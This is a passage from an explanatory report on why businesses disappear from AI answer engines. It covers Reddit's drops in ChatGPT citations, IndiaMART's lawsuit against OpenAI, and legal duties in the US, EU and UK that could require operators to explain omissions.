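These shares describe pages that an engine passes over, and a sudden loss probably has a different mix of causes. If ErgoChair's page answered the question in September and hasn't changed, it probably still answers it in October, so technical faults and changes in the engine are probably more common causes of a sudden loss than the 29% share implies. An unchanged page can still go out of date, however. ChatGPT often adds the current year to its queries, so a page headed "Best office chairs 2026" may match them less well from 1 January 2027. The taxonomy also leaves out every page that the engine never retrieved.

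Tian and colleagues built a program that edits a page, checks whether the engine now cites it, and tries again. On a simulated engine, the program raised the citation rate from 57% to 80% of test questions. When they told ChatGPT to fetch the original and edited pages, the rate rose from 39% to 48%. The edits didn't help some pages. The program added course descriptions and prerequisites to a university's page on machine learning, but the simulated engine still cited Coursera, the large course platform, for the best online courses.

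One result suggests that a firm can lose citations without anyone judging its page. With 50 competing pages, the engine cited the unedited target page in 43.6% of cases when it kept the top ten pages, and in 29.9% when it kept only five. If an operator halved the number of pages its engine reads, perhaps to save money, a firm could therefore lose nearly a third of its citations.

### Reddit's two falls

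The best-documented losses are Reddit's. In the summer of 2025, its citations in ChatGPT rose by 87% while ChatGPT's referrals to websites overall fell by 52% in a month, according to an analysis by Josh Blyskal of Profound reported in TechEDT's *ChatGPT referral traffic to websites drops by 52% in one month*. That September, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from roughly 10% to around 2%, as Klonick and DiResta (2026) recount in *Invisible Source Skew*. Reddit's stock price fell by more than 10%.

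OpenAI gave no public explanation, so outsiders offered their own. At about the same time, Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. Kevin Indig, a search marketing adviser, argued that this kept the companies that sell Google's results to firms such as OpenAI from reaching lower-ranked results, where Reddit threads often appear. The analytics company Semrush thought the change was too small to explain the whole fall, and suggested that ChatGPT had also cut back on sources it had cited heavily. If Indig was right, Reddit lost most of its ChatGPT citations because Google changed a technical setting.

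The second fall came in August 2026. Reddit's share averaged 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August, then 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, according to figures from the tracking company Promptwatch in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). At least three causes are possible:

- Reddit had begun to require a login on the older version of its site in July, as *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* points out, so crawlers may have lost access.
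- On 8 August, ChatGPT began to aim many more of its background searches at single websites. The proportion rose from 0.37% to 16.8% in a day.
- Promptwatch may have had a fault in its own data collection, which it says it can't rule out.

The dates don't fit any cause very well. Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations held steady for weeks after the login rule, then slipped from the high 3% range to the mid 2% range on 8 August. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* notes that the larger drop came six days later, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows of any change at that time. Promptwatch also found falls of 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode over the same period, so a change at Reddit might account for a small part of the loss. The rest is probably specific to ChatGPT.

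OpenAI told reporters that it doesn't set a fixed level of visibility for any site and that ChatGPT still cites Reddit, according to the marketing agency Something Inc.'s *The internet's most-cited source vanished from ChatGPT in four days* (2026). Both statements could be true after an 86% fall. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked for a change in ChatGPT's standing instructions that would discourage it from using Reddit and found none, but he had to rely on leaked copies because OpenAI keeps those instructions hidden.

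Reddit has a licensing deal with OpenAI, and journalists and investors follow its share of citations, yet the cause of the drop is still unknown. Reddit could also play down the loss by saying that AI systems account for little of its traffic. A chair maker would have less help finding the cause and might not be able to dismiss the loss.

### Four parties and one contract

Several companies may be involved in producing one answer. Yahoo's answer engine, Scout, runs on Anthropic's model Claude and uses Microsoft's Bing for search results, according to Momentic (2026), a marketing agency. If ErgoChair dropped out of Scout's answers, Yahoo, Anthropic and Microsoft could each truthfully reply that their own part works as intended, and ErgoChair has no contract with any of them.

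It makes sense for Yahoo, as the operator, to answer first for a firm's disappearance. It chose the model and the search supplier, wrote the instructions, and can record which pages each search returned. It can't see why Bing dropped a page, but it can require an explanation in its contract with Microsoft, which ErgoChair can't do. Anthropic could reasonably owe Yahoo a warning before it replaces a model, and perhaps the chance to run both versions side by side. It would be unreasonable to expect Anthropic to know how the new model will affect chair makers.

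ErgoChair has a contract with its GEO agency, which may have caused its disappearance from AI answers. If the agency planted reviews on forums and an engine now distrusts pages about ErgoChair, ErgoChair bears the loss, whether or not it knew about the reviews. Its contract should therefore give it a list of every page and account the agency used, and the right to have them removed. A guaranteed position in AI answers would be easy to enforce in theory, but an honest agency can't offer one because the lists in those answers hardly ever come back in the same order.

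Sometimes ErgoChair itself is the cause. OpenAI uses one crawler to collect pages for search and another to collect text for training, so a manager who wants to keep the firm's text out of training can block the wrong crawler and remove the site from ChatGPT's search.

### The IndiaMART case

An Indian court has considered whether a firm can demand to appear in AI answers. IndiaMART, a large online marketplace for businesses, sued OpenAI in December 2025. It complained that ChatGPT left out its links and sent users to the sellers' websites, even when users asked for products from IndiaMART.

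Unlike Reddit, IndiaMART learned why its content was missing. OpenAI said it withheld the content because the US Trade Representative had put the site on its 2024 list of "notorious markets" associated with intellectual property violations. IndiaMART replied that the list had no legal force, and that ChatGPT still linked to other marketplaces on it, including Taobao and Shopee.

Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur of the Calcutta High Court at first sided with IndiaMART, writing on 24 December that the company seemed to be "selectively discriminated and unjustifiably excluded without any logic", according to Bar and Bench's *“Strong case”: Calcutta High Court in IndiaMART suit against OpenAI*. He ordered nothing because OpenAI had not yet appeared in court.

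On 20 May 2026, after hearing OpenAI, he dismissed IndiaMART's request for an interim order. JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), a law firm's note, sets out his reasons. IndiaMART had no right under any contract, statute or constitutional provision to have its links shown. Its loss was purely economic, and a private company ordinarily has no duty to promote another's business. OpenAI's use of the American list was an internal business decision that the court would not review. The court would have had to keep supervising any order to include the links. IndiaMART had also once blocked ChatGPT from crawling its site, which weakened its claim to urgent relief.

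The judge left room for a different outcome at trial and called for legislation on the liability of AI platforms, but neither is likely to help IndiaMART now. On 17 November 2026 its lawyer told the appeal court that the parties had settled, and Justice Basak's order in *Indiamart Inter Mesh Limited vs Open Ai Inc. And Ors* dismissed the appeal because IndiaMART no longer pursued it. The order does not give the settlement terms. The May ruling is therefore one judge's early and provisional view, but it is the most direct one available.

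### Rankings as opinion in American courts

American courts have protected search engines on a different ground, freedom of speech. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), an Oklahoma company that sold advertising on highly ranked websites complained that Google had deliberately lowered its PageRank score. A federal court dismissed the case, holding that the score was Google's opinion of a site's importance, which nobody could prove false, and that the First Amendment protected it even if Google had lowered it on purpose.

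In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), writers who supported democracy in China sued the search engine Baidu for leaving their work out of its results in the United States. The court in New York compared Baidu to a newspaper editor who decides what to print, and dismissed the suit.

ErgoChair would do no better with these precedents, and perhaps worse. A written answer looks more like the operator's own speech than a list of links does, so a judge who protects the list should readily protect the answer too. But the comparison with an editor assumes somebody made a choice. When the Supreme Court considered social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same protection applies if a company leaves the decision to an AI system. That question remains open, and a firm could raise it if it vanished from answers because of a model update that nobody examined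 for its effect on sellers.

Free speech is also a weaker defence in competition cases. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court stopped a newspaper with a local monopoly from refusing advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a rival radio station. An answer engine with similar power that dropped firms for advertising elsewhere could face the same argument. ErgoChair would first have to prove that the engine had such power and dropped it for that reason.

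### Damages in Europe

European firms have won money over search rankings, but only under competition law. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay the price comparison site Idealo about €465 million, and Klarna won its Stockholm case the following July. Both claims relied on the European Commission's finding that Google had favoured its own comparison service. National courts can't contradict such a finding, so a claimant can concentrate on showing what it lost.

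ErgoChair couldn't use this route against ChatGPT, because no authority has found that OpenAI dominates a market and OpenAI doesn't sell chairs. Even against Google, ErgoChair would need to show more than a low rank or absence from answers, because the Google Shopping rulings concerned Google treating rivals worse than its own service.

### Why a false statement is easier to challenge

If an engine falsely tells Alice that ErgoChair is under investigation for fraud, ErgoChair can save the answer, prove it false and ask the operator to remove it. Two Munich publishers did roughly this after Google's AI Overview linked them to fraudulent schemes. Google didn't correct the overview after they sent a formal warning, and a court held Google responsible, according to ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026). Google plans to appeal, according to techhelp.ca's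 *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. The Frankfurt court that dismissed a surgeon's claim had also accepted that Google can be liable for false summaries.

Such cases can still fail. A Georgia court rejected the radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI because the journalist who received the false information didn't believe it, PPC Land reported. If the engine just leaves ErgoChair out, the claim lacks several things that Walters's claim had.

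An answer that leaves out ErgoChair contains no statement about the firm that could be proved false. "Firm A makes the best chair" is an opinion and doesn't mention ErgoChair. According to SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India’s IT Act?*, the Calcutta court relied on this point when it found no falsehood, deception or publication, and held that silence alone gives no right to sue.

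An answer that names three chairs leaves out every other chair on the market, so ErgoChair has to show why it deserved a place more than the other omitted chairs did. It then has to prove that the answer would have included it if the operator had behaved properly. That takes the kind of statistics described above and often data that only the operator holds.

The remedies differ too, because an operator can correct a falsehood by deleting it, but to correct an omission, a court would have to order the operator to recommend a firm, probably in place of another, and then check thousands of varying answers to see whether it had obeyed.

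The Calcutta court thought that ChatGPT probably creates its answers rather than passing on other people's material. If so, OpenAI has a weaker defence against claims over false answers, but a stronger argument, when a firm is left out, that it may decide whom to mention.

Some omissions amount to false statements. If Alice asks which makers sell chairs with a ten-year warranty and the engine answers that only Firms A and B do, the answer is false if ErgoChair sells them too, even though it doesn't mention ErgoChair. ErgoChair should save answers that contain words such as "only" or "all", because they contain claims it could disprove.

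### Matching causes to duties

Most firms will never sue, so they depend on what the operator is required to tell them. The table includes an eighth cause, exclusion under a written policy, as happened to IndiaMART.

| Cause | Who can put it right | Existing duty | Missing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Nobody needs to | None | Publishing how much answers vary |
| Unreadable page | The firm | None, though Google reports such errors voluntarily | The same reports from every engine |
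| Change in the search index | The index supplier or the operator | In the UK, Google must announce material ranking changes from 17 December 2026 | Notice from suppliers to operators, and from operators to firms |
| New model | The operator | In the EU, keeping the description of main ranking factors current | A test of which kinds of firm lose mentions |
| Automatic demotion | The operator | The same British notice | An individual appeal |
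| Manual action | The firm, then Google | In the UK, a proper reply to a request for reconsideration | The same from other engines |
| The firm's own opt-out | The firm | In the UK, Google may not punish it in ordinary rankings | A plain warning of what each control switches off |
| Exclusion under a policy | The operator | In the EU, seeing the complaint if one led to the exclusion | The reason in every case |

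Reddit's first fall illustrates a gap in the British notice rule. Google didn't change any ranking when it stopped serving 100 results at a time, so it probably would not have had to announce the change, regardless of its effect on engines that relied on those results.

Opting out is also less of a free choice than the table suggests. In the United States, the magazine publisher Penske Media has sued Google, alleging that Google makes it accept AI summaries of its articles to stay in the search index. PYMNTS reported that Google has asked the court to dismiss the case.

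Some of the missing duties would be harder to meet than others. An operator can't explain a random omission, and it may not be able to explain what a new model does. Wen and colleagues propose a "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows alternative evidence. These would let Alice see some of what the engine passed over, but ErgoChair still wouldn't learn why it lost its place. When an operator has put a site on a list, though, it knows why and could send a short notice with the reason and a date. IndiaMART could then have argued with OpenAI about the American list before going to court.
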